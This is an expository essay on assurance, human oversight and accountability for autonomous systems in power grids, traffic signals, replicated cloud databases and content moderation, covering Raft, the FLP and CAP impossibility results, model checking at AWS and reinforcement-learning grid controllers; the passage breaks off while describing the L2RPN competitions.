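# Assurance and accountability for autonomous systems in power grids, traffic control, cloud databases and content moderation

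## What the four systems decide and what oversight means

Software now runs a good deal of public and commercial infrastructure. It opens and closes switches on power lines, sets how long a traffic light stays green, chooses which machine in a cluster holds the leading copy of a database, and takes down social media posts. Such software is an *autonomous decision system*, meaning that it selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It may follow fixed rules or use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions an engineer wrote.

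Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. This definition covers some very simple machinery, and they concede that no sharp line separates autonomous systems from the rest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise covers both systems built on predefined rules and systems built on AI.

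*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. An *assurance case* is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Accountability* is an identified party's duty to explain a decision, submit it to review and bear the consequences. Either assurance or accountability can exist without the other. A utility may have years of test results for a switching program but no agreement with its supplier about who pays if the program cuts power to a hospital. A platform may have to explain each removed post to the user affected while having little evidence that its software removes the right posts.

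### Four ordinary decisions

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's list of what any controller needs: a goal, including the safety constraints it must enforce; a way to change the process it controls; a way to observe that process; and a model of how the process behaves. Leveson holds that accidents often happen when the model does not match the real process. The list is useful for examining all four systems because they differ a good deal in how much they can observe.

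Suppose a tree brings down a wire on a suburban feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and shops. Trees and other vegetation caused a quarter of the 266 outages that five American utilities reported for the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). A protection relay, a device that watches current and voltage, detects the fault and trips a circuit breaker, and everyone beyond the breaker loses supply. Software for fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) can then reroute power around the damage. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* describes how one commercial product does this. The program confirms from a lockout signal that the breaker has opened for good, reads fault indicators along the feeder to find the damaged section,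 and runs a power-flow calculation using the loads from before the trip. It then opens a switch on each side of the damage and closes a normally open tie switch to a neighbouring feeder, which restores supply to customers outside the isolated section.

The program can change only the positions of switches, but its decision also affects people who never lost power, because the neighbouring feeder now carries extra load. An operator can reverse the switching in moments, but not an injury to a passer-by if the program sends current into a wire lying on the ground. The program decides using fixed rules and a physical calculation. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes control-room uses for grid operators like itself in which machine learning supplies forecasts and recommendations to human operators. Learning controllers that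 would help keep the wider grid stable are still mostly confined to simulation.

A traffic signal works with less information. Detectors, often loops of wire under the pavement, register a waiting or passing vehicle as a "call". The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, explains how the controller uses these calls. A green lasts at least a set minimum. After that, each vehicle that clears the detector restarts a timer, and the green ends when the timer runs out while someone is waiting on a conflicting approach. If traffic never leaves a long enough gap, the green ends at a set maximum, typically 50 to 70 seconds on a large road with a speed limit above 40 miles per hour.

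A traffic signal controller may lengthen a green, cut it short or skip a phase that nobody has requested. For drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, the result is usually a few seconds of delay, which the controller cannot undo. Its failures often waste time without directly endangering anyone. For example, a broken detector normally requests a green continuously, so the green on that approach runs to its maximum in every cycle. The controller does all of this by fixed rules. Where engineers add machine learning, the learned part generally chooses the next phase or its length, but it cannot change the minimum green or the yellow.

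The database decision rests on thinner observation still. A cluster practises *replication*: it keeps copies of the same data on several machines and carries each change to all of them. In the common arrangement one copy leads, accepting every change first, and its machine sends the others a short message at regular intervals. When the messages stop for longer than a set timeout, the remaining machines vote for a new leader, and work switches to the winner. This is a *failover*, an automatic move from a failed component to a standby. (A majority rule governs the vote, for reasons that belong to the proofs of how copies stay in agreement.)

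The machines that vote on a new leader follow fixed rules, and they can observe only that the current leader has stopped responding. They cannot tell whether it has crashed, lost its network connection or merely stalled for some seconds, so an engineer who sets the timeout must choose between needless elections and long waits. During the changeover, every application that needs to store data must wait or fail. The cluster can hand leadership back later, but in designs where the leader confirms a change before enough other machines hold it, a badly timed failover can permanently lose that change.

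Of the four systems, only content moderation relies mainly on machine learning. When someone uploads a post, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) scores how likely the text or image is to break one of the platform's rules. It may also use reports from other users and the account's history. If the score passes a threshold, the software removes the post, reduces its reach or sends it to a human reviewer. Staff choose the threshold and the scale of penalties, and the software can check uploads against a list of known forbidden files without machine learning. The decision affects the author, the audience and anyone the post depicts. Restoring a removed post takes one command, but an announcement of tonight's demonstration is of little use next week. If the platform leaves up a private photograph, it cannot recall the copies that strangers have made.

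All of these decisions can be made without a language-model agent, which is a program that uses a language model to plan and issue commands. However, such agents have begun to do some of the surrounding work.

### How much time there is to ask

A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and a *human on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Which of these is feasible depends first on the time available. The times in the table assume a grid running at 60 cycles per second. Those for databases and posts are rough orders of magnitude, since settings and workloads vary widely.

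| Decision | Typical time | Can a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay detects a fault | A few milliseconds to about 17 | No |
| Relay and breaker clear the fault | Under about 100 milliseconds | No |
| Signal controller extends a green | 1 to 4 seconds for each gap | Not across a whole city |
| Cluster replaces a silent lead copy | About a second to half a minute | Yes, but changes to the data must wait |
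| Platform removes a post automatically | Seconds or less after the upload | Only for a small share of posts |
| FLISR reroutes a feeder by itself | Under a minute | Yes, at the cost of a longer outage |
| FLISR reroutes after an operator's check | 5 minutes or more | Yes, and an operator does |
| Platform removes a post after human review | Hours, sometimes days | Yes, and a reviewer does |

A person cannot react quickly enough to intervene before a relay acts. Traffic engineers commonly allow a driver one second to react to a yellow light, a signal the driver expects. A relay and its breaker could clear a fault in a tenth of that time. Fisher and colleagues point out that designers often trade the scope of a system's autonomy against its level. The relay is an extreme case because it acts with full autonomy but performs only one task.

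Requiring a person to approve each traffic signal change is impractical more because there are so many signals than because the decisions are fast. A police officer can direct one intersection by hand, and sometimes does, but no city can station an officer at every signal to approve each extension of a few seconds. In content moderation, volume also rules out prior approval for most posts.

With feeder rerouting, utilities have a real choice between automatic switching and human approval. Oracle offers the same program in a closed-loop mode and in a manual mode that requires an operator to intervene before any device moves, and the U.S. Department of Energy had results from both arrangements. Compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the software, fully automatic switching cut the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, and operator-validated switching cut it by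 about 35%. But the count includes only interruptions of more than five minutes, and a manual check itself takes five minutes or more, so a customer whose power returns in the sixth minute still counts as interrupted. The gap is much smaller when measured in customer-minutes without power, which fell by 53% with automatic switching and 47% with operator validation.

Even these figures make the comparison look more reliable than it is, because nobody assigned the two modes at random. CenterPoint Energy in Houston required manual validation, while Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran fully automatic systems. NSTAR in Massachusetts moved from one mode to the other during the project. The networks differed, and presumably so did the weather. The figures support only the modest conclusion that waiting for a person on a feeder makes results somewhat worse, but by little enough that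 a utility could reasonably accept it.

### Three places for oversight

People can oversee an automated system before deployment, during operation or after a decision, so a person who cannot approve an action in time can still govern it at another stage. EDPS recognises all three stages and regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. This seems right for welfare applications, the sort of decision EDPS mostly has in view. It is doubtful for a database failover that finishes before the on-call engineer can respond, and it cannot hold for a relay, which acts before anyone could intervene. In those cases people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, through the settings.

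The utilities with automatic rerouting found as much. Full automation typically required extensive validation and calibration before anyone let it run unattended, so the operator's five-minute check turned into months of work by engineers. The product of such work is a set of *safe operating limits*, the range of states and actions within which a controller is allowed to act. Traffic engineering has an unusually clear example. FHWA gives a formula for the total length of the yellow light and the red interval that may follow it before the cross street gets a green:

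change period = *t* + 1.47*v* / [2(*a* + 32.2*g*)] + (*W* + *L*) / 1.47*v*

Here *t* is the driver's reaction time in seconds, *v* the approach speed in miles per hour, *a* the braking rate in feet per second squared, *g* the slope of the road (positive uphill), *W* the width of the intersection and *L* the length of a vehicle, both in feet. The factor 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second. The first two terms give the yellow interval, which is long enough that a driver too close to stop can still reach the intersection. The last term gives the red interval, during which that driver crosses. With the usual values (a one-second reaction, braking at 10 feet per second squared, a 20-foot vehicle), a level approach at 40 miles per hour to an intersection 70 feet wide needs about 3.9 seconds of yellow and 1.5 of red. An engineer sets these times in advance, and the controller has no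 authority to shorten them, however heavy the traffic.

A limit is effective only if something reliably enforces it. An *interlock* is a separate device or program that blocks a forbidden action even if the main controller orders it. The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual, Second Edition* describes a "barrier" in the signal sequence that prevents conflicting movements from running at the same time. The barrier is part of the controller's own logic, so a fault in the controller could in principle defeat it. American signal cabinets therefore also contain a separate monitor that watches the lamp circuits and switches the intersection to flashing mode if conflicting greens appear. Dobbe gives a reason to separate safeguards from machine learning models in the same way. Training makes unsafe outputs less likely but doesn't rule them out, so designers should expect the model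 to fail and focus their scrutiny on the safeguards around it.

For oversight during operation, EDPS adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the system's decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's public employment service formally met the first condition. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but in practice it largely decided the category, because advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

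After a decision, oversight takes the form of logs, audits, appeals and investigations. Its value depends partly on whether the harm can still be undone. A successful appeal restores a post, but an inquiry into a blackout can only help to prevent the next one. Its value also depends on what the system recorded. Fisher and colleagues note that certification sometimes has to consider why software acted as well as what it did. They contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid a crash. Similarly, if the log of a database failover records only the change of leader, an investigator can't tell whether the old leader had failed or the network was slow.

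EDPS (2026) advises making oversight proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where a high risk to people's rights is likely. This principle guides how much oversight a system needs, but not where in the process people should be involved. For example, a relay protects lives but operates without human attention at the instant it acts, while a person may review a mildly rude comment.

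### Settled and disputed standards

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. By that definition, two conflicting green lights are a hazard even on an empty road. Similarly, two database leaders must never both commit conflicting changes, and a feeder must not exceed its rated current. An engineer can write down each of these requirements, and a machine can check it.

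People dispute whether a post breaks a rule. A user may quote a slur to condemn it, or post a photograph of a dead child from a war zone as news or as a taunt. Two trained reviewers may read the same policy and disagree, each with reasons. EDPS similarly distinguishes confirming that an image shows a person driving, which is quick, from judging whether the driving is an infraction, which takes longer. Yet the reviewers EDPS describes have only seconds to assess each flagged item, so most of the hours in the table must be waiting time.

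The difference affects what assurance can mean. Fisher and colleagues call software reliable if it meets its requirements consistently and therefore makes good decisions in all situations. Sometimes a good decision means following a rule, such as stopping at a red light, but they do not try to define what makes a decision good in general. That is reasonable for a signal controller, whose requirements others have already agreed. In content moderation, however, deciding what counts as a good decision is the hardest part. A *false positive* is a harmless item that a classifier wrongly marks as a violation, so counting false positives requires first deciding which items were harmless. An accuracy figure for a moderation classifier therefore measures agreement with whoever labelled the test items. When no test can show that a removal was correct, people must rely more on accountability, through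 the reasons the platform gives and a review by someone other than the first decision-maker.

Each of the four systems involves some decisions that people agree on and others that they dispute, so the contrast is not strictly between machines and speech. Traffic engineers agree that signals must never show conflicting greens, but they disagree about how long the minimum green should be. According to FHWA, some justify 15 seconds or more at certain intersections and others use as little as two. How long a pedestrian should wait to keep traffic moving on a main road is a question of fairness, which no interlock can settle. Moderators have little to argue about when an image is an exact copy of one that a court has already ruled illegal, but most moderation decisions are open to dispute.

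### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can establish that a property, such as agreement between copies of the data, holds in every possible run of a design, provided the real machines satisfy the proof's assumptions. Simulation can expose a controller to failures that no utility would permit on a live grid, but the results are only as reliable as the model of the grid. A street trial measures what happened to real traffic at particular intersections over a particular period. An accuracy test measures how often a classifier agrees with human labels on a chosen sample. Experiments on people who supervise automation can show whether they notice its errors and act in time. Records of decisions and appeals show what a platform did, how often it reversed itself and who complained, but seldom whether uncontested decisions were right. An incident investigation can reconstruct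 how one failure happened, including interactions that no test covered, but cannot by itself show how common such failures are. Legal texts specify who owes an explanation, a remedy or a penalty, but not whether anyone enforces the duty.

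## Proofs that copies of a database stay in agreement

Cloud providers replicate data because disks, machines and sometimes whole buildings fail, but the copies can come to differ. Suppose three machines each hold an account balance of 100 and a customer deposits 50. If the network loses the message to the third machine, it still holds 100 while the others hold 150, and the answer to a later query depends on which machine receives the query. Delays can also make copies differ even when every message arrives, because machines may receive the messages in different orders. If one command sets a price to 20 and another raises it by 5, a machine that receives them in that order ends with 25, while one that receives them in reverse ends with 20.

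Copies of a database stay in agreement if every machine starts from the same state and applies the same commands in the same order. A *consensus protocol* is a procedure for agreeing on that order even when some machines fail. These protocols consist entirely of fixed rules that fit in a few pages, so engineers can prove things about them that nobody can prove about a content classifier.

### Majority arithmetic

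A database with five copies of its data can confirm a write once three copies have stored it. A later read also consults three. Since 3 + 3 is greater than 5, the two groups must share at least one copy, so the read always reaches a copy that holds the new value. A version number on each value shows which of the three answers is newest. If any two copies fail, the other three can still handle reads and writes.

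With *n* copies, a write confirmed by *w* of them and a read from *r* of them share at least one copy whenever *w* + *r* > *n*. If a database with five copies confirmed writes after only two, machines A and B might hold the new value while a reader consulted C, D and E. Requiring all five copies for a write would allow reads from just one, but a single failed machine would then block every write. If reads and writes each require a majority, the database needs 2*f* + 1 copies to survive *f* failures. Four copies tolerate no more failures than three, because a majority of four is three and a second failure still stops the cluster.

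Overlap between majorities does not by itself determine which of two simultaneous writes comes first. Many designs therefore have a leader decide the order, and the leader is also chosen by a majority.

### How Raft elects a leader and commits a change

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a consensus protocol designed to be easier to understand than its main predecessor, Paxos. If the leader stops sending messages, each of the other machines, called followers, waits for a randomly chosen period, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, before starting an election.

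Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each election opens a new one. The follower adds one to its term number, votes for itself and asks the other machines for their votes. Each machine votes once per term and saves its vote to disk before replying, so it cannot vote again in that term after a restart. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader. If the votes split, the term ends without a leader and another begins. The random waiting times make a second split unlikely. Messages between machines carry term numbers. A machine rejects any request from an older term, and a leader that receives a newer term number steps down at once.

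The leader adds each change to the end of its log, a numbered list of commands, and labels it with the current term. It then sends the new entry to the followers, together with the position and term of the entry before it. If a follower's log does not match at that point, the follower rejects the entry. The leader then goes back one entry at a time until the two logs agree, and replaces whatever the follower holds after that with its own entries. Once a majority of machines hold an entry from the leader's own term, the entry is committed, and the leader applies the command and confirms it to the client.

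Now let five machines, A to E, run with A leading in term 4, and let a network fault cut off A and B from the other three. A continues to act as leader. It accepts a change that sets a balance to 150 and copies it to B, but two copies are not a majority, so A never confirms the change. Meanwhile C, D and E stop receiving A's messages, and C wins term 5 with three votes. C accepts a change that sets the balance to 80, stores it on three machines and confirms it. For a while two machines act as leader, but only C can commit anything. When the network recovers, A receives a message from term 5 and steps down, and C overwrites the unconfirmed entry on A and B. (During the fault A could still give a reader an old balance, so a careful implementation makes a leader contact a majority before it answers a read.)

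A new leader must also hold every change that earlier leaders committed, or it would erase the ones it lacks. Raft ensures this by having each machine refuse to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The log whose last entry has the later term is more up to date, and if the terms are equal, the longer log is. A committed change is stored on a majority of machines, and a new leader needs votes from a majority. The two majorities again overlap, so at least one machine both stored the change and voted for the new leader. The leader's log must have been at least as up to date as that machine's, and Ongaro and Ousterhout show by contradiction that such a log must contain the change.

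A Raft leader decides that an entry is committed by counting copies only if the entry comes from its own term. Without this restriction, Raft could lose committed data. Suppose that in a cluster of five machines, A leads in term 2, copies an entry to B and crashes. E wins term 3 with votes from C and D, writes a different entry at the same position in its log, and crashes too. A returns, wins term 4 and copies its old entry to C. Three of the five machines now hold that entry, so without the restriction A would treat it as committed. But if A crashes again, E can return and win the next election, because its last entry dates from term 3, later than anything on B, C or D. E will then overwrite the old entry on every machine. Under the restriction, the old entry commits only when a later entry from A's current term does, since committing an entry also commits everything before it in the log.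 Engineers could test a cluster for years without producing this sequence of crashes, which is a practical reason to want a proof.

The arithmetic also depends on all machines using the same count of how many are in the cluster. If a cluster grows from three machines to five and they switch to the new count at different moments, two of the original three, still using the old count, could elect one leader while the other three machines elect another. During such a change, Raft requires separate majorities from the old group and the new one.

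Ongaro and Ousterhout measured how quickly a five-machine cluster recovers by repeatedly crashing its leader. When every follower used the same timeout, split votes kept the cluster without a leader for more than 10 seconds. Spreading the timeouts over just 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With a spread of 50 milliseconds, the longest time without a leader in 1,000 trials was 513 milliseconds.

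### Two impossibility results

Raft keeps the copies in agreement however late the messages are, but it does not guarantee that an election ever ends. A theorem from 1985 explains why a designer has to give something up. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol in a fully asynchronous system can guarantee that the machines will reach agreement if even one may crash unannounced. In an *asynchronous* system, messages can take any length of time and machines can run arbitrarily slowly. The machines in such a system have no synchronised clocks, cannot use timeouts, and cannot tell a dead machine from a slow one. The theorem holds even if the network eventually delivers every message exactly once and the machines have to agree only on a single 0 or 1.

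The proof concerns undecided states, from which the machines could still settle on either value. At least one starting state must be undecided. Otherwise there would be two starting states, differing in the input of only one machine, of which one always led to 0 and the other to 1. If that machine crashed before doing anything, the rest could not tell the two states apart and would have to reach the same decision in both. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, the system can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be undecided. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives but no machine decides.

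Such a run may be extremely unlikely. The theorem no longer applies if a designer assumes something about timing, or requires a decision only with probability 1 rather than in every possible run. Raft uses timeouts and random waits, and guarantees progress only when messages travel much faster than the election timeout and the timeout is much shorter than the usual time between crashes.

The CAP theorem concerns lost messages rather than crashed machines. In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch defined the three terms precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means the copies behave like a single copy, so a read that starts after a write has finished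 returns the written value or a later one. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means both guarantees must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and the network loses every message between them. A client writes a new value to the first group, which must accept it to be available. Another client then reads from the second group. That group must answer, but nothing it has received shows that a write occurred, so it returns the old value. Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result even for machines that have timers and a known limit on the delay of any message that arrives. Timers do allow a weaker service that returns stale data only when messages are lost, and only for a limited time after the network recovers.

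During a partition, a designer must give up either a response from every working machine or the guarantee that responses are current. In the Raft example, A and B are working but cannot confirm writes, so the cluster is "unavailable" in the theorem's strict sense, although a customer who can reach C, D or E may notice nothing. Brewer later called the popular "2 of 3" version of his idea misleading, because designers can handle partitions explicitly and achieve some of each property. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch describe large systems that make different choices for different parts. They also treat both impossibility results as examples of a wider conflict between *safety*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and *liveness*, meaning that something good eventually does. They report that consensus is possible if message delays eventually settle within limits for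 long enough and fewer than half the machines crash.

### Accepting conflicting writes and merging them

Some databases continue to accept writes on both sides of a partition and merge the results afterwards. This may suit a count of page views, where refusing a write does more harm than a temporary disagreement, but it is riskier for money. Suppose two copies of an account both hold 100 when the link between them fails. One copy accepts a deposit of 50 and stores 150, and the other accepts a deposit of 30 and stores 130. A common merging rule keeps the value with the later timestamp. If that value is 130, both copies end at 130 instead of the correct 180, and the deposit of 50, which the bank had confirmed, disappears in what engineers call a lost update.

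Storing the operations, +50 and +30, would be better because adding them to the original 100 gives 180 in either order. Even so, merging cannot enforce a rule that depends on both copies at once, such as a ban on overdrafts. If each copy approves a withdrawal of 80 from the original 100, the merged balance is −60, even though each copy correctly checked that the account had enough money.

Such databases usually guarantee *eventual consistency*, which means that if the writes stop, the copies will in time become identical. *Safety and Liveness* (2012) classes this as a liveness property and objects that a system can satisfy it trivially. Two copies that both settle on the wrong balance of 130 satisfy it, and so would a database that discarded every write. An assurance case for such a database must therefore also specify what the merge preserves.

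### Searching a design for errors

Hand-written proofs can contain mistakes, and few teams have time to write one for every design change. *Model checking* automates much of the work. An engineer writes a specification that precisely describes the states in which a system can start, the steps it can take and the properties it must have. A program then works out every state the system can reach and checks the properties. If one fails, the program prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

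In a smaller example, two programs make the same two deposits to a single copy of the account. Each program reads the balance, adds its deposit and writes the total. The two reads and two writes can occur in six orders. In two of them, one program finishes before the other starts, and the balance ends at 180. In the other four, both programs read 100 before either writes, and one deposit is lost. This is a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when events happen in certain orders. A model checker would report a counterexample, such as the first program reading 100, the second reading 100, the first writing 150 and the second writing 130.

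With ten such programs there are more than two quadrillion possible orders, so ordinary testing covers almost none of them. A model checker does not have to replay every order, because many lead to the same state. The number of states still grows so quickly that engineers usually check a small version of the system, with perhaps three machines and a handful of changes. The search is exhaustive only for that version, whereas a general proof can cover any number of machines.

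Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have used formal specifications and model checking since 2011 (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, 2014). They wrote their early specifications in TLA+, a mathematical language created by Leslie Lamport, who also devised Paxos. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+. Since 2019 AWS has therefore developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as communicating state machines, a form closer to ordinary programming.

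Their clearest example is the storage service S3, which AWS moved from eventual consistency to a guarantee that a read reflects the latest completed write. This required difficult changes to the index that S3 uses to look up stored objects, and modelling in P helped AWS remove several design bugs early in development. For the Aurora database, AWS found through models in P and TLA+ that a commit across several machines could take 1.5 network round trips instead of two without losing safety. Markus, in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, quotes a 2022 Amazon paper on another database, DynamoDB, whose engineers specified its core replication protocol in TLA+. Before the code went into use, model checking caught subtle bugs that could have made DynamoDB lose or corrupt data.

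AWS also applies lighter methods directly to code. For ShardStore, a component that stores S3's data, engineers wrote down the correct behaviour and tested the program against it with automatically generated inputs and simulated failures. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* reports that this work found 16 bugs and required about 14% more code. Full formal verification can take up to ten times as much effort as building the system.

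All these accounts come from Amazon. They give convincing examples of errors that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. But they do not count the errors that the models did not reveal, or compare these teams with similar teams that only used testing, so they cannot show how many faults remain.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof of Raft covers a formal specification of about 400 lines, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of C++ in the program that Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote from the same design. A proof-checking program confirmed that later leaders hold all committed entries, but it relied on supporting claims that no program had checked. The gap between proof and program was wider for Paxos. Published descriptions omitted so much of what a working system needs that the builders of Chubby, a Google service, expected their final protocol to be unproven.

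Ongaro and Ousterhout hoped that an easier protocol would lead to better implementations. In their study, 33 of 43 students scored higher on a Raft quiz than on a Paxos quiz, with mean scores of 25.7 and 20.8 out of 60. This is evidence that Raft is easier to learn, but only indirect evidence that programmers make fewer mistakes with it. Many serious mistakes are in code that a protocol's specification may barely describe. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which examined catastrophic failures in distributed systems and traced 92% of them to bad handling of non-fatal errors.

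AWS narrows the gap between specification and code in two ways. PObserve, a tool from 2023, compares a running system's logs with its P specification and can detect forbidden behaviour only after it has occurred and been logged. For a few security components, AWS proves properties of the code itself. Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, has an implementation with proofs of several security properties. Customers run a separate program written in another language, and engineers compare the two by testing.

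Raft's proof also assumes that a faulty machine simply stops, and that whatever it saved to disk is still there when it restarts. A machine that restarts without its saved vote can vote twice in one term, so two leaders may be elected. Raft's rules for committing changes do not depend on clocks, but some databases add a shortcut for reads that does. To save a round of messages, they let the leader answer reads alone for a fixed period, during which no other machine may take over. A leader whose clock runs slow may keep returning old values after a successor has committed new ones.

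Proofs also commonly leave out load. When a service slows down, client programs stop waiting and resend their requests, which can keep the service overloaded long after the original surge has passed. Brooker and Desai count such *metastable failures* among the most important causes of cloud downtime. Proofs of safety and liveness do not capture these failures well, so AWS increasingly studies them with simulation tools, which Brooker and Desai describe as still at an early stage.

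Finally, a database depends on automation outside its replication protocol. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB became unreachable in one region in October 2025 after a delayed program overwrote a newer plan for the service's network addresses with an old one. The program had checked that its plan was current only once, at the start, whereas a Raft machine checks the term of every request. Younas (2025) later used a model checker to study a simplified version of this race, acknowledging that he already knew what had gone wrong. Agreement between the copies also does not protect against a mistaken command. If a maintenance script, or a language-model agent with an administrator's permissions, deletes a table, the protocol will delete it from every copy.

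## Simulation tests of learning controllers for power grids

Researchers test learning controllers for power grids mainly in simulation, where a controller can cause thousands of simulated blackouts without affecting real customers. They rely on simulation because a grid's behaviour depends partly on weather, ageing equipment and the choices of millions of customers, and nobody has a complete specification of these. By contrast, engineers can prove that Raft keeps copies of a database in agreement because they wrote all of its rules.

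### How a grid stays stable

A grid stores very little energy, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If a large power station fails, the other generators slow down, and the supply frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe). Within seconds, governors on the remaining generators open valves to admit more steam, gas or water. A central program, *automatic generation control*, then adjusts selected generators every few seconds until the frequency returns to normal. Every few minutes, another program finds the cheapest combination of power station outputs that keeps the lines within their limits.

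The voltage at every point in the transmission system must also stay within a set band, and generators typically follow a voltage schedule from the system operator, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020). Relays operate separately from these controls. They clear faults and may also disconnect a line that stays overloaded for too long. Its power then shifts to other lines and can overload them too.

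People supervise these layers from control rooms. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States has about 140 main and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. When a line nears its limit, operators can *redispatch* generators, reducing output at one power station and increasing it at a better-placed one. They can also open or close switches to change the grid's *topology*, the way its parts connect.

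Governors, automatic generation control and most relays follow fixed rules. Machine learning has been used longest in forecasting, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* lists demand forecasts among its earliest uses in the industry. It is newer in protection. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by the PES PSRC committee of relay engineers, lists the detection of high-impedance faults by neural networks as an emerging application. In such a fault, for example when a live wire lies on dry ground, the current may be too small for an ordinary relay to detect. The learning controllers in this section would instead take over the operators' work of redispatching generators and switching lines.

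### The N-1 criterion

Suppose two identical lines run from a group of power stations to a city, and each can carry up to 100 megawatts (MW). When they carry 160 MW in total, each carries 80 MW and stays within its limit. If lightning disconnects one line, all 160 MW shifts to the other, putting it 60% over its limit. Unless someone cuts the flow quickly, a relay will disconnect the second line too.

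The *N-1 criterion* is the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after losing any single component. In this example, it caps the transfer at 100 MW, which is what one line can carry alone, so each of the two lines normally runs at half its limit. Three such lines could carry 200 MW under the same rule.

In a larger network, the power from a lost line spreads over many others. Engineers estimate the result with a *line-outage distribution factor*, *L*, which gives the share of the lost line's flow that shifts to another line:

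flow after the loss = flow before + *L* × flow on the lost line

For the two parallel lines, *L* is 1, so the surviving line carries 80 + 80 = 160 MW. If *L* were 0.3, a line carrying 70 MW would take on another 0.3 × 80 = 24 MW, for a total of 94 MW.

A network with 186 lines can lose a single line in 186 ways and a pair of lines in 17,205 ways. The N-1 criterion covers only single losses, so after each failure operators must return the grid to a state that could survive another.

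### How a controller learns

A substation often has two *busbars*, heavy conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation electrically and sends power along different routes, at almost no cost. The difficulty is the number of options. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of 39 test tasks developed with grid operators, give the number of possible rearrangements at one substation as

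2^(*lines* + *generators* + *loads* − 1) − 2^(*generators* + *loads*) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 arrangements. A substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000. Operators today choose among these arrangements from experience, because no known method finds the best one for a large grid in reasonable time.

*Reinforcement learning* is machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is the information the controller receives at each step, such as the load on each line, the output of each generator and which lines are out of service. An *action* might move a connection to another busbar or raise a generator's output. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Marchesini and colleagues use a weighted sum of three terms: one for every step the grid survives, one that rises with spare line capacity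 and falls with overloads, and one that subtracts the cost of redispatch and lost energy.

Training adjusts the controller's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward. Rewards further in the future usually count for less. If each five-minute step reduces the weight by 1%, a blackout 24 hours ahead counts for only about 6% as much as one now. The controller may therefore relieve an overload with actions that leave the grid weaker the next day.

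A reward also does not forbid any action, so a controller may allow a brief overload if the expected reward elsewhere is large enough. Researchers can add explicit constraints, but common training methods convert these into penalties on the total violation over a whole run. A controller could then satisfy the constraint on average and still badly overload a line for ten minutes. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that limits at every moment describe a grid's needs better, but that existing algorithms can often handle limits on the total more easily.

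### The competitions

Much of the research grew out of *Learning to Run a Power Network* (L2RPN), a series of competitions that ran from 2019 to 2023 on software from RTE, France's transmission operator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. Each entry had to run a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps, choosing from more than 70,000 switching actions, and could also adjust generators. Lines that stayed overloaded disconnected automatically, and the run ended as soon as any customer lost power. In one track, an "opponent" program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track tested entries on mixes of renewable and conventional power that had not appeared in training.

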